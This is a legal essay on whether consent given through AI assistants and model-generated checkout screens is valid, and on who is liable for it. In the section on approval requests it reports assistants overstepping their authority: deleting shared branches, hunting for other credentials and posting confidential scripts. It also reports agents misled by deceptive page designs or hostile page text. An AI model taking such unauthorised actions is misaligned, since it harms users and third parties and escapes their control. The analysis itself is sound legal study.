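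DeMott's view that the assistant is an instrument hurts the woman's case in one way and helps it in another. A principal can sometimes escape a contract by proving that her agent had no authority to make it, but a person who used an instrument cannot argue this, so the woman would find it harder to disown the click. However, agency law also charges a principal with notice of facts that her agent knows, if they are material to the agent's duties. If the assistant is only an instrument, that rule does not automatically charge her with notice of the twelve-month term.

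DeMott would still borrow the doctrine of apparent authority from agency law. Under it, a principal is bound by her agent's acts if she led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent was authorised to do them. DeMott thinks this could provide a basis for liability when a user presents software to outsiders as able to act on her behalf. Mik agrees that the software is a tool but doubts that the doctrine is needed, because the user of a tool is responsible for what it does anyway. The doctrine also requires the outsider to see the principal and the agent as separate parties, and a customer chatting with a shop's bot may think she is dealing only with the shop.

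The same doubt applies in reverse to a customer's assistant. If the gym's server receives what looks like an ordinary visit from her browser, the gym believes that she clicked and has no belief about anyone's authority to act for her. The ordinary objective test would then be enough to treat the click as hers. If the assistant identifies itself, the gym at least has reason to wonder what she has allowed it to do.

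Desai and Riedl (2026) find agency law more useful, as a list of concerns that software should address. They argue that modern software engineering already addresses several of them, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines a human agent. For example, the law can make a disobedient human agent pay compensation afterwards, whereas a payment server can refuse any charge above $35. If they are right, being unable to sue an assistant matters less than DeMott's account suggests. But this works only for limits that someone has built into the software, and an instruction like "don't sign me up for anything long" is much harder to enforce in code than a price limit.

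### Who was browsing on Amazon

The most important American ruling on assistants so far is the Ninth Circuit's decision of 4 August 2026 in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. The case concerned hacking law, not consent, but the court had to decide who is acting when an assistant visits a website.

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that when a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of her browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which analyse them and send back instructions on where to go next. Only her own browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store, and Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November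 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a California equivalent. In March 2026 a trial judge temporarily barred the assistant from the site.

The Ninth Circuit lifted that order because Amazon was unlikely to win on either statute. The federal act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read this to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It was therefore the user who accessed Amazon. According to ZwillGen, Amazon had argued that the assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed its navigation, which made it more than a passive browser feature. The court was also concerned that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users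 criminally liable for shopping with an assistant.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt and left the ruling in place.

The reasoning fits well with section 14 and with DeMott's view. If the visit is the user's act because the assistant is her tool, it is natural to treat a click during that visit as her act too. But the court did not decide this. It limited its holding to "access" under the hacking statutes and wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The result also depended on the route the messages took, and might differ for an assistant that runs in a browser on its developer's servers and contacts the shop from there.

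The opinion addresses contracts only in a footnote, where the court notes that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. If the user is the visitor, she is also the one who breaks a term that forbids AI assistants, perhaps without knowing that the term exists. Commenting on McCarthy's post, Goldman worries that sites will add more such terms, and that people will then face legal risk unless they check that they are allowed to visit every service they use. He also expects courts to look more closely at how much a provider does to help. The provider could at some point become the one who acted, but the court did not define that point.

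### Notice that only software read

Even if the click is hers, the terms bind her only if she also had actual or reasonably conspicuous notice of them. The cases on that test concern what a person would notice. People can easily miss small grey type below a large button, but a program that reads the page's code picks it up as easily as the headline. A seller could argue that such a program always has notice. It would be strange, though, if a notice too faint to bind a customer who looked at the page did bind her when her assistant read it instead.

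The uniform act partly helps the seller. Under section 15, an electronic record counts as received when it reaches a system that the recipient uses for such records and can retrieve them from, even if no individual is aware of it. The official comment compares this to a person never reading a notice that came in the post, but adds that receipt does not settle whether the record has any legal effect. Another comment says that a carmaker that announces a recall on its website cannot rely on the act to validate that notice to someone who never visited the site. The woman would argue that she never visited the gym's site either, and the gym would reply that her tool had visited it.

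A court could treat the user as knowing whatever her assistant processed, as agency law does with a human agent. Mik urges caution because the doctrine was made for human knowledge, and what a model "knows" is hard to extract from its weights. This objection is weaker for a web page than for a model's general knowledge, because an assistant like Comet's takes screenshots. If it keeps them, they show which text it received, though not that it treated the text as important enough to pass on.

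A court could instead judge the screen as if the woman had looked at it herself, which seems the better approach. It keeps the existing case law, does not reward sellers for notices that only a machine would find, and does not let customers avoid ordinary terms just by sending software. A person who asks an assistant to join a gym should expect the gym to have terms. Under this approach, if a human visitor would have noticed the link, the terms would probably bind her, subject to the usual defences. A clearly displayed twelve-month minimum would bind her too, and her complaint would be about the assistant's summary.

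Laws that require more than assent are harder to satisfy through an assistant. Section 8 of the uniform act preserves other laws on how a seller must display information. Under the federal rules on subscriptions, the consumer must also give express informed consent to the charge. The woman knew about the $30, so her "yes" might supply that consent. But the gym has no record of what her assistant told her and can prove only that software pressed a button.

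Consent to data use under EU law is even more doubtful. Suppose the checkout also asks to share her location with advertisers, and the assistant presses "Yes" because this looks like the quickest way to finish. She asked it to sign her up for a gym and gave no instruction about her location, so it is hard to see how that "Yes" could be a specific and informed indication of her wishes.

### Assistants on deceptive pages

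Letting an assistant click for the user would be safer if assistants were good at avoiding deceptive designs. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested this with 700 web tasks, 600 generated for the study and 100 taken from real websites. Each contained a deceptive design that pushed the assistant towards an outcome its user did not want. The designs succeeded against assistants in more than 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% against people. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were more susceptible. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the rates may have changed.

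If the pattern persists, a customer who sends an assistant to a misleading checkout could be worse off than one who goes herself, though her legal position should be no worse. A price hidden behind a "Details" link would mislead a reasonable consumer, so a regulator could presumably challenge the page in the usual way even if only an assistant had viewed it. A page that misleads assistants but would not mislead a person is a harder case because the main consumer protection tests are based on how people would react.

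### How people answer approval requests

Many assistants ask the user for approval before taking an important step. In principle, this restores human consent where it matters. The best figures on how people respond come from Claude Code, an assistant for programmers that can run commands on their computers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

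A careful person might also approve 97% of requests, since most are probably for harmless, routine commands, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

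The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's classifier, a separate AI model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved and missed only six that a tester had refused. Another 110 got past both. Testers also refused less often as a session went on, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

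Anthropic has an interest in these results. It published them to explain why it was switching customers from manual approval to the classifier, which lets its product work for longer without interruption. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Judging the classifier also requires its rate of false alarms, because a classifier that blocked every command would block 100% of the dangerous ones. The earlier post gives this rate for an earlier version, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's own staff.

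Even with these reservations, a figure as low as 13.6% is hard to explain by the artificial setting alone. The drop over the session is the most useful result for judging consent, because it suggests that each request makes answers to later ones less meaningful.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, a model graded the sessions, and people who choose manual approval may do different work from people who do not.

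These figures are about programmers and commands. A request to spend $360 is easier to understand than a line of code, and people may well read it more carefully. But someone whose assistant has already asked forty times that day for permission to open a page or fill in a form could easily approve the gym payment the same way they approved the others.

### What the "yes" covers

An approval covers only what a reasonable reader would take the request to mean. Assistants often go further than that while trying to help. Anthropic lists examples adapted from its log of internal incidents:

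| What the user wanted | What the assistant did | Why the permission did not cover it |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program) | Tried to delete branches on the shared server | She may have meant only the copies on her own machine |
| "Cancel my job" | Picked the running job with the most similar name | The job could have belonged to a colleague |
| A task that needed a login | Searched for other credentials when the login failed | They could have been issued for another purpose |
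| Help with a faulty script | Tried to post the script on an outside website | She may have considered it confidential |

All of these actions are related to the user's goal, but an action can be useful for a goal without being permitted. Anthropic's classifier treats whatever the assistant chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and it counts "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction.

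The rule is difficult to apply. An early version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the assistant had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorising the action. A judge would face the same problem with the gym. The woman said "join" and "under $35 a month", and a twelve-month contract at $30 fits both phrases, but she would probably say she never agreed to it.

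The assistant's wording makes consent harder to judge, because the assistant writes the request and the user often has little else to go on. Anthropic removes the assistant's explanations from what the classifier receives, because a persuasive explanation might lead to a bad decision. A person answering an approval request usually sees the explanation before deciding. Hostile text on a web page can also distort the request, so that the user approves something different from what the assistant is about to do.

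An approval request is therefore a consent screen, and should be judged by whether it states the operative terms. If the assistant had asked, "Shall I join? $30 a month after a free month, for at least twelve months," the woman's "yes" would have covered the whole deal. The same "yes" to "Shall I continue?" would have covered almost nothing, though her reply would look identical in a log.

### Whether a habitual "yes" is valid

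Under contract law's objective test, agreement depends on a person's outward act, so someone who approves a clear request without paying attention has still agreed to it. If the assistant's message had stated the twelve months and the user had typed "yes" without reading it, she would have little basis for complaining to the gym. The gym cannot know how carefully she reads messages from her own software, and the law would be unworkable if every distracted click were void.

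Her approval is weaker evidence in a dispute with the assistant's provider, which chose how often to ask and how to word the requests, and may have data showing that people stop reading them. A reasonable provider with figures like Anthropic's would not take the fifty-first "yes" in a session as proof of a considered decision. This is an inference from the general rule that the meaning of an act depends on what the other side had reason to believe. It suggests that a seller could rely on a habitual approval that would be a poor defence for the provider.

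Even where a statute requires informed consent, the user's attention matters only indirectly. The tests mostly depend on whether the business gave clear information that a reasonable person would have understood, not on whether this user was concentrating. Ignoring a clear request would probably not invalidate her consent, and studying a vague one would not make it valid. A clear request buried among fifty trivial ones is harder to judge, because the clutter comes from the number of screens rather than the layout of any one. Courts already count a crowded page against a seller, and the same argument could apply to too many requests in a day.

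### One broad permission or many small ones

If people stop reading frequent requests, an assistant might do better to ask once, in advance, for permission for a whole class of actions. Some of Anthropic's data supports this. Users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work. They may reject many of these plans because they are poor solutions, not because they are dangerous, but either way they evidently read and think about them.

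The permissions people actually grant in advance are less encouraging. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets it run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter has nearly the same effect, because a Python program can run other commands, but someone who allows "python" may think she has permitted one tool. A quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips the permission checks.

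A broad permission is therefore better consent only if the user can tell how broad it is. "Join any gym within a mile, up to $35 a month, that I can leave at any time" covers the facts that matter, and she can decide on it once with her full attention. "Handle my subscriptions" covers far more, and she can't know when she agrees to it which prices, terms or uses of her data she is accepting. It might make the resulting contracts binding, since she chose to use the tool, but it would be poor evidence of informed consent to any particular charge. It would also almost certainly fail the EU's requirement that consent to data use be specific.

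A limit in the permission also protects her only against her own assistant. The gym does not know that she ruled out long commitments, so it can still rely on the click unless it receives the limit in a form it can check, such as a signed payment authorisation. Individual approval has the advantage of coming after the assistant has found an offer, so the request can state the actual price and minimum term.

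The woman could combine the two methods. She could give advance permission for searching, comparing and filling in forms, because these cost her nothing or can be undone, and individually approve anything that charges her, commits her or discloses her data. She would then see a handful of requests a week instead of dozens a day, and would be more likely to read them. This prediction is based on the drop in attention that Anthropic measured, and has not been tested.

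Anthropic has removed most approval requests. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have used the classifier by default. Customers who had never chosen a setting get a notice in the product, and those who had chosen another may be asked whether to switch. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The classifier may well prevent more harm than a tired person would, but it only predicts what the user would allow, and she has not consented to the individual action. Customers who never changed the setting gave even their general permission only by leaving a default in place. For assistants that make contracts for consumers, the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would require the consumer to choose how much the assistant may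 do without asking, so leaving a default in place would not be enough.

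## Deciding who answers for the screen and what they owe

A customer who disputes her consent on a fixed checkout page usually faces only the seller. A generated screen can involve four companies: the seller that deployed the generator, the platform that displayed the screen, the developer whose model wrote it, and the supplier of the customer's own assistant. The managers who set the sales target may be personally liable too. No reported decision seems to have divided responsibility for a generated consent screen among these parties. Under existing rules, the seller bears most of the responsibility, and the others are liable mainly for their own faults.

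### The seller and its chatbot's promise

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, on the day their grandmother died. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline gave no reduction after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied within a week, but never got the reduction. An airline representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

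Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The link to the correct rule did not help Air Canada, because customers need not check one part of a website against another. The same reasoning would apply to the gym that promised "Cancel any time" above a link to a twelve-month commitment.

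Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between what he understood Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. His stated aim was to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement, but the award in effect made the airline keep its chatbot's promise. By that measure, the gym's customer would not have to pay the $270 for her last nine months.

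The decision has little authority. A small-claims tribunal decided the case on paper. The traveller had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada gave no evidence of how the chatbot worked, so the decision does not establish whether it used a language model, or what care would be reasonable for one. The airline also did not produce the contract terms it relied on. The total in the decision seems to be wrong, since the two fares add up to C$10 more. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers it an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The case also concerned a careless false statement, not consent, and a seller with evidence of thorough testing might have a better chance of showing that it took reasonable care.

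### Blaming the machine in California

California has barred Air Canada's argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies when a plaintiff sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that she alleges harmed her. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts. Its wording is broad enough to cover the gym, the developer of the gym's model and the supplier of an assistant.

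A letter supporting the bill, published by the University of San Diego (2025), compared AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner cannot shift the blame to it. The letter added that AI has no bank account or liability insurance, so blaming the AI would leave injured people without compensation.

The statute bars one defence but creates no new claim, so the customer must still prove misrepresentation, deception or some other wrong. The defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, offer evidence about causation or foreseeability, and try to show that someone else was partly at fault. The gym could therefore argue that the customer knew about the twelve-month term from an email and would have joined anyway, or that the platform cut off half the sentence.

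Sellers could use foreseeability to bring back much of what the statute excludes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in *AB 316* (2025) that autonomous systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply ordinary liability rules to them. Late amendments, dated 2 September 2025 in the California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis, then clarified which defences and evidence remain. A seller cannot argue that the model acted by itself, but apparently can still argue that nobody could have expected the model to write what it did. That argument should be weak for a consent screen, because researchers have repeatedly found deceptive designs in the output of models with sales goals.

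The statute can also work against consumers. Someone who sends an assistant to a shop has "used" artificial intelligence, so if the assistant harms the shop and the shop sues her, she also cannot argue in her defense that the assistant acted autonomously.

### The UK's comparison with employees

The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reached a similar position without new legislation. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published on 9 March, treats a business as responsible for an AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. It also advises businesses to consider how they will prompt the agent to obtain any consents that consumer law requires.

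A company that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the CMA's guidance is not legally binding. But according to HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026), the CMA's new direct enforcement powers cover conduct by AI agents just as they cover human conduct. Those powers let the CMA decide that a company has broken the law and fine it without going to court first.

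Under the guidance, businesses should test an agent before release, monitor it, have someone with suitable experience review its work regularly, and correct it quickly, especially when it deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers. One suggested method is A/B testing, which compares two versions on different groups of users. If the gym's test counts only sign-ups, following this advice could make its screens worse. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the CMA's companion paper, does warn that manipulative design becomes more likely when agents optimise for engagement or conversion.

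### The platform that displayed it

Suppose a landscaper's customer orders through a form that a remote AI agent composed and another company's application displayed. Under the CMA's approach, the landscaper is responsible for the form even though he wrote none of it. The other company's responsibility depends on what it contributed. It helped cause the defect if its styling turned a readable notice into pale grey type, but the case against it is weaker if it accurately displayed a false sentence that came from elsewhere.

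In the United States, the platform would probably invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability as publishers of information that someone else provided. That protection is doubtful if the platform's own model wrote the sentence, because the platform arguably provided the information itself.

Plaintiffs also try to avoid section 230 by attacking a product's design instead of its content. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* describes this strategy in cases against Meta in March 2026, one of which produced a $6 million award, half of it punitive. A complaint that an application put the renewal terms beneath a large button is fairly easy to frame as a design complaint. But the Meta cases were about harm to children, and extending the strategy to an unwanted subscription would be a considerable step.

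### The developer of the model

Under American law, a company can be liable for supplying others with the means to deceive consumers, even if it never deals with those consumers itself. The most useful recent guide is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing service that could produce customer reviews from very little input. In 2024 the FTC alleged that this gave subscribers the means to deceive, and Rytr accepted a ban on offering any service for generating reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC concluded that its complaint had not described a violation and cancelled the ban in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*.

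The FTC listed three situations in which a supplier may be liable. A developer of a general-purpose model fits none of them easily.

| Situation | Applied to a model that writes consent screens |
|---|---|
| The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, and they use it on consumers | Arguable, since the model wrote the words, but the FTC treated Rytr as the maker of a tool, not of its customers' reviews |
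| The product is inherently deceptive | Unlikely for a general model, which has many honest uses; more likely for a product sold as a way to hide renewal terms |
| The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the product to break the law | Possible if the developer has seen this seller's instructions or received complaints about its screens |

The original complaint alleged that some Rytr users generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. The FTC found this insufficient because nothing showed that Rytr knew, or should have known, that anyone had used the reviews to deceive, or even published them. Less evidence would be missing for a consent screen, because a system that composes a checkout at the time of use normally shows it to a customer at once. But the developer would still need some reason to know what the particular seller was doing, and a general finding that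 its model promotes sellers' goals would probably not be enough.

In *Rewriting Rytr*, Reed Smith expects the FTC to use this theory less. But the order does not bind courts or state attorneys general, and a later Commission could change course again. The FTC also said it would keep pursuing businesses that use AI to deceive, so the seller's exposure to enforcement is unchanged.

A seller may have trouble passing the cost back to its supplier. In its terms for business customers, OpenAI promises to cover claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property, subject to exceptions. The terms contain no similar promise for claims that the output misled a consumer.

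### Product liability, and the losses it leaves out

In the EU, developers will soon face a stricter rule, though it will seldom help with a bad consent screen. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. It applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Its recitals, which explain its purpose, treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. They also state that a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

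The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves, so a customer who paid €30 a month by mistake, or unwittingly shared her location, must rely on other laws. The recitals also exclude information from the definition of a product, so a developer could argue that a misleading sentence is information and therefore not a product, even if the model that wrote it is software.

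The directive fits some approval requests much better. If an assistant asks "Shall I tidy up your storage?", the user replies "yes", and the assistant deletes ten years of family photographs, the loss is a type of damage the directive covers, unless the user can restore them from a free backup. The directive does not cover work files that a programmer loses in the same way.

The user's approval of the deletion may not free the supplier from liability. Under the recitals, a warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe, and reasonably foreseeable use includes mistakes caused by a lack of concentration. The recitals give the example of a person operating machinery, but the reasoning applies quite naturally to somebody who has answered fifty approval requests that day. A court may still reduce compensation if the user was at fault.

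The directive also makes a case easier to prove. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company does not. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from either. Under certain conditions, an online marketplace can be liable if it fails to identify a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier within a month of the claimant's request.

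American product liability cases against AI companies have so far concerned harms other than unwanted charges. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes twelve coordinated cases in which plaintiffs allege psychological harm from ChatGPT. A claim over an unwanted charge would be harder to win, because American courts generally do not let people use product liability to recover purely financial losses.

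### Terms that make the user responsible

Suppliers of assistants have tried to settle who is responsible by contract. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what their dots do on their behalf, including purchases. Users must give clear instructions, set appropriate limits and review the assistant's actions. If a payment goes wrong, they must promptly raise it with the bank or payment provider. In the section on dots, OpenAI does not promise to compensate users for mistaken purchases.

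SpaceXSI, the company behind Grok, goes further. Under its *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, users bear all the "consequences, costs, or liabilities" of what Grok does for them. They must also indemnify the company, which means covering its losses from claims connected with their use. The company limits its own liability to $100 or the amount the user has paid it, whichever is greater, except in cases of wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

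A supplier can rely on such terms only if the user agreed to them, and two federal rulings in 2026 found that Grok's sign-up screens had not obtained that agreement. The terms also apply only between the user and the supplier. A gym cannot use them to prove that the user accepted its twelve-month commitment, and they do not bind a regulator.

Some of this wording might fail even if the sign-up screen is perfect. American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, roughly one that is grossly unfair and that the weaker party had no real chance to negotiate. But they often uphold limits on liability, and AI companies will argue that a free or cheap service could not exist without them. California's new statute doesn't clearly change this. It stops the supplier from using the assistant's autonomy as a defence, but it preserves other defences, including contractual limits on liability.

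European consumers have more protection. Under EU law, an unfair standard term does not bind a consumer, and no contract can exclude liability under the new product liability directive. In its European terms, which partly reflect these rules, SpaceXSI removes the indemnity, accepts responsibility for reasonably foreseeable losses, and says it does not limit its liability where doing so would be unlawful.

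OpenAI's wording leaves room for argument too, because it covers transactions made "on your behalf". A user who set a $35 limit can argue that the assistant did not make a $350 purchase on her behalf. It seems reasonable to hold her to purchases that followed her instructions, but much less reasonable to make her pay when the assistant disobeyed them or left the essential term out of its approval request. Similarly, the safeguards in the CMA research paper's example of a personal finance agent include compulsory confirmation of high-risk actions and clear liability if the agent exceeds the customer's instructions.

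### Managers, and evidence of engineering

A sales target does not by itself make a manager liable. Liability would presumably depend on the manager's authority and knowledge, as in the FTC's case against Amazon's executives. Deciding whether the business engineered its customers' assent therefore partly requires finding out what particular people knew.

Many claims succeed without proof of intent, so evidence that the consent screen was deliberately engineered matters most for fines that depend on knowledge, for managers' personal liability, and for contractual limits on liability that do not cover wilful misconduct.

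| Evidence | What would suggest engineering | What the seller might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | "Keep the renewal terms out of the way" | "Increase sign-ups" is an ordinary business goal |
| The metric | Software chose screens by acceptances alone | Every shop counts its sales |
| Test results | The gym learned that fewer people knew the price, and kept the screen | It measured only clicks and never learned this |
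| Complaints and refunds | They rose after a new version appeared, and nobody investigated | Some customers regret any purchase |
| Internal warnings | An employee reported the missing price, and a manager left the screen in use | The warning never reached the manager |

The instructions are the most direct evidence, but the combination of evidence usually matters more. A gym that asks for more sign-ups has done nothing unusual, but if it also lets software discard every screen that states the price clearly, and then receives three hundred complaints about surprise charges, it will struggle to call the result an accident. According to ArentFox Schiff, Epic Games changed its purchase buttons only after the FTC began investigating. The firm also notes that companies receive far more complaints than regulators do, and generally sooner. Under Colorado's rules, competitors' use of the same design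 is not a defence.

These rules give businesses a reason not to check whether customers understand the consent screen. If a gym asks new members what they think they will pay, the answers may become evidence against it, whereas it could plead ignorance if it never asked. The law only partly corrects this, by sometimes counting deliberate ignorance against a business. The gym is mainly at risk if it finds misunderstandings and leaves the screen unchanged, because fixing the screen would give it good evidence of care.

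ArentFox Schiff advises companies to review their screens under legal privilege, which generally protects confidential legal advice from disclosure. But a seller usually cannot show a court the favourable reviews while withholding the rest, so it may be unable to use them to prove its diligence. Privilege also does not protect the screens or the complaints themselves.

Withholding evidence is also risky. Air Canada never showed what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal inferred that the airline's evidence would not have helped its case and accepted Moffatt's figure. A court might draw a similar inference if a gym saved its instructions to the model but refused to produce them.

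### "Nobody can read them all"

A seller with 100,000 generated screens will say that it could not have checked each one. An employer cannot listen to every conversation its sales staff have, either. ArentFox Schiff accepts that a seller cannot check every screen, so it recommends checking samples. The CMA wants a human in the loop, but in its examples it asks for regular review by an experienced person, not approval of every message.

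The comparison with staff helps the customer more than the seller, because an employer is generally responsible for what a salesperson tells a customer on the job, whether or not a manager was listening. The gym also created the problem by generating thousands of screens, presumably because it expected to earn more, when it could have shown everybody one screen that a lawyer had read. The customer had no part in that choice and could not inspect anybody else's screen.

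Holding sellers strictly responsible for the price and renewal terms need not end useful generated explanations, because a seller can keep those terms in fixed text and let a model explain the membership. It is reasonable to object to making sellers pay for every stray sentence, since some would then abandon explanations that would have helped customers understand the deal.

The difficulty of reviewing the screens is a better reason to blame the gym less than to let it keep customers' money. Suppose a sensible testing programme missed a fault that removed the price from 100 of the 100,000 screens, and the gym corrected it the day it found out. That would be a good reason for a small penalty or none, but not for letting the gym keep $30 a month from 100 people who never saw the price. The law follows this distinction only roughly. A customer can cancel a contract for a material misstatement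 without proving fault, but damages for negligent misrepresentation, the claim in *Moffatt*, depend on a lack of reasonable care.

### Who pays for what

"Invalid consent" can lead to several consequences, and they do not all fall on the same party or benefit the customer.

| Consequence | Who bears it | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| A clause or the whole contract does not bind her | The seller | Usually freedom from the clause or from future payments; she may still owe for what she used |
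| Refund or damages | Usually the seller; the assistant's supplier if its own fault caused the loss | Money |
| Reversal of an unauthorised payment | Her bank or card issuer at first, often the seller in the end | Money, if the payment counts as unauthorised |
| Deletion of data | The seller, the companies it shared the data with, and perhaps whoever trained a model on it | Control over her data, but no money by itself |
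| Penalty | The seller, and sometimes its managers | Nothing, unless the order adds refunds |

Losing a clause can matter more to a seller than paying any single refund. If the gym's arbitration clause fails, the customer keeps her membership and still owes for it, but she can take her dispute to court, perhaps as part of a class action.

"Unauthorised" has a narrower meaning in payment law than in ordinary speech. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's loss when somebody else takes money from her account without authority, often to $50 if she reports it promptly. A customer who pressed the gym's button because the screen hid the price has probably authorised the first payment for her bank's purposes, even though her consent is invalid under consumer protection law. The Act also requires her written or similarly authenticated authorisation for regular withdrawals from a bank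 account and, unlike ROSCA, lets her sue over a breach herself.

Payments by an assistant fit that Act badly. If the assistant is merely her tool, as DeMott argues, the bank can say she made the payment herself. If it counts as somebody else, the bank can say she gave it access to her account, and the Act generally treats such payments as authorised until she tells the bank to stop them. OpenAI tells users to take errors to the bank, but the bank may therefore owe some of them nothing.

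The consequences for data reach the most parties. When a customer in the EU withdraws a valid consent, earlier uses of her data remain lawful. If her consent was invalid from the start, the gym needed another legal ground for everything it did with the data, and it probably has none for sharing her location with advertisers. It would then have to erase the data and, where feasible, tell the companies that received it. She may also claim compensation for any harm. In the United States, ArentFox Schiff warns that regulators may require a business to give up the algorithms it built with improperly collected data, and cites the FTC's 2021 order against the photo app Everalbum. If a supplier had trained its screen generator on the gym's data, such an order could harm the supplier more than the gym.

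For the woman whose assistant joined the gym, the outcome depends largely on where the fault lay. Suppose she too leaves after three paid months, with $270 in dispute. If the gym's checkout hid the twelve-month minimum, she probably owes nothing more, and the gym bears the loss. If the checkout stated the minimum clearly but her assistant left it out of the approval request, the contract probably binds her, and she would have to seek compensation from the assistant's supplier. If the supplier's liability is validly capped at $100, she would still lose $170 even if the supplier admitted its mistake. The developer of the gym's model would be unlikely to pay her anything in either case.

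## Building and checking a consent screen that holds

Whether a generated consent screen obtains valid consent depends largely on which parts of it the seller allows the model to write. The seller has three practical options.

| Choice | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed screen | A lawyer can read it once, and a witness can describe what every customer saw | It can be equally bad for everybody, and it cannot answer a customer's question |
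| Fixed operative terms with a generated explanation around them | The price, the renewal and the button stay correct, while the model explains the offer in words that suit the customer | The explanation can contradict the terms or draw attention away from them |
| Full generation with automatic checks | It can adapt the whole screen to any language, device or disability | The checks catch only faults that somebody anticipated, and the seller must prove each screen separately |

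Fixed terms with a generated explanation suit most charges and requests for data. A gym with a single plan may gain so little from a generated explanation that an entirely fixed screen is better. Generating the whole screen is hard to justify for a charge, because most of its benefits to the customer, such as plainer language or an answer to her question, belong in the explanation, which the model can write without also writing the price.

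### Filling in the operative terms

The operative terms should come from the record that the seller's billing system will use to charge the customer. At the gym, this would take four steps:

1. The checkout program creates a record of the offer, with the gym's legal name, the plan, the price, the date of the first payment, the renewal interval, the minimum term and the way to cancel.
2. A template prints these values in sentences that a lawyer has approved in each language.
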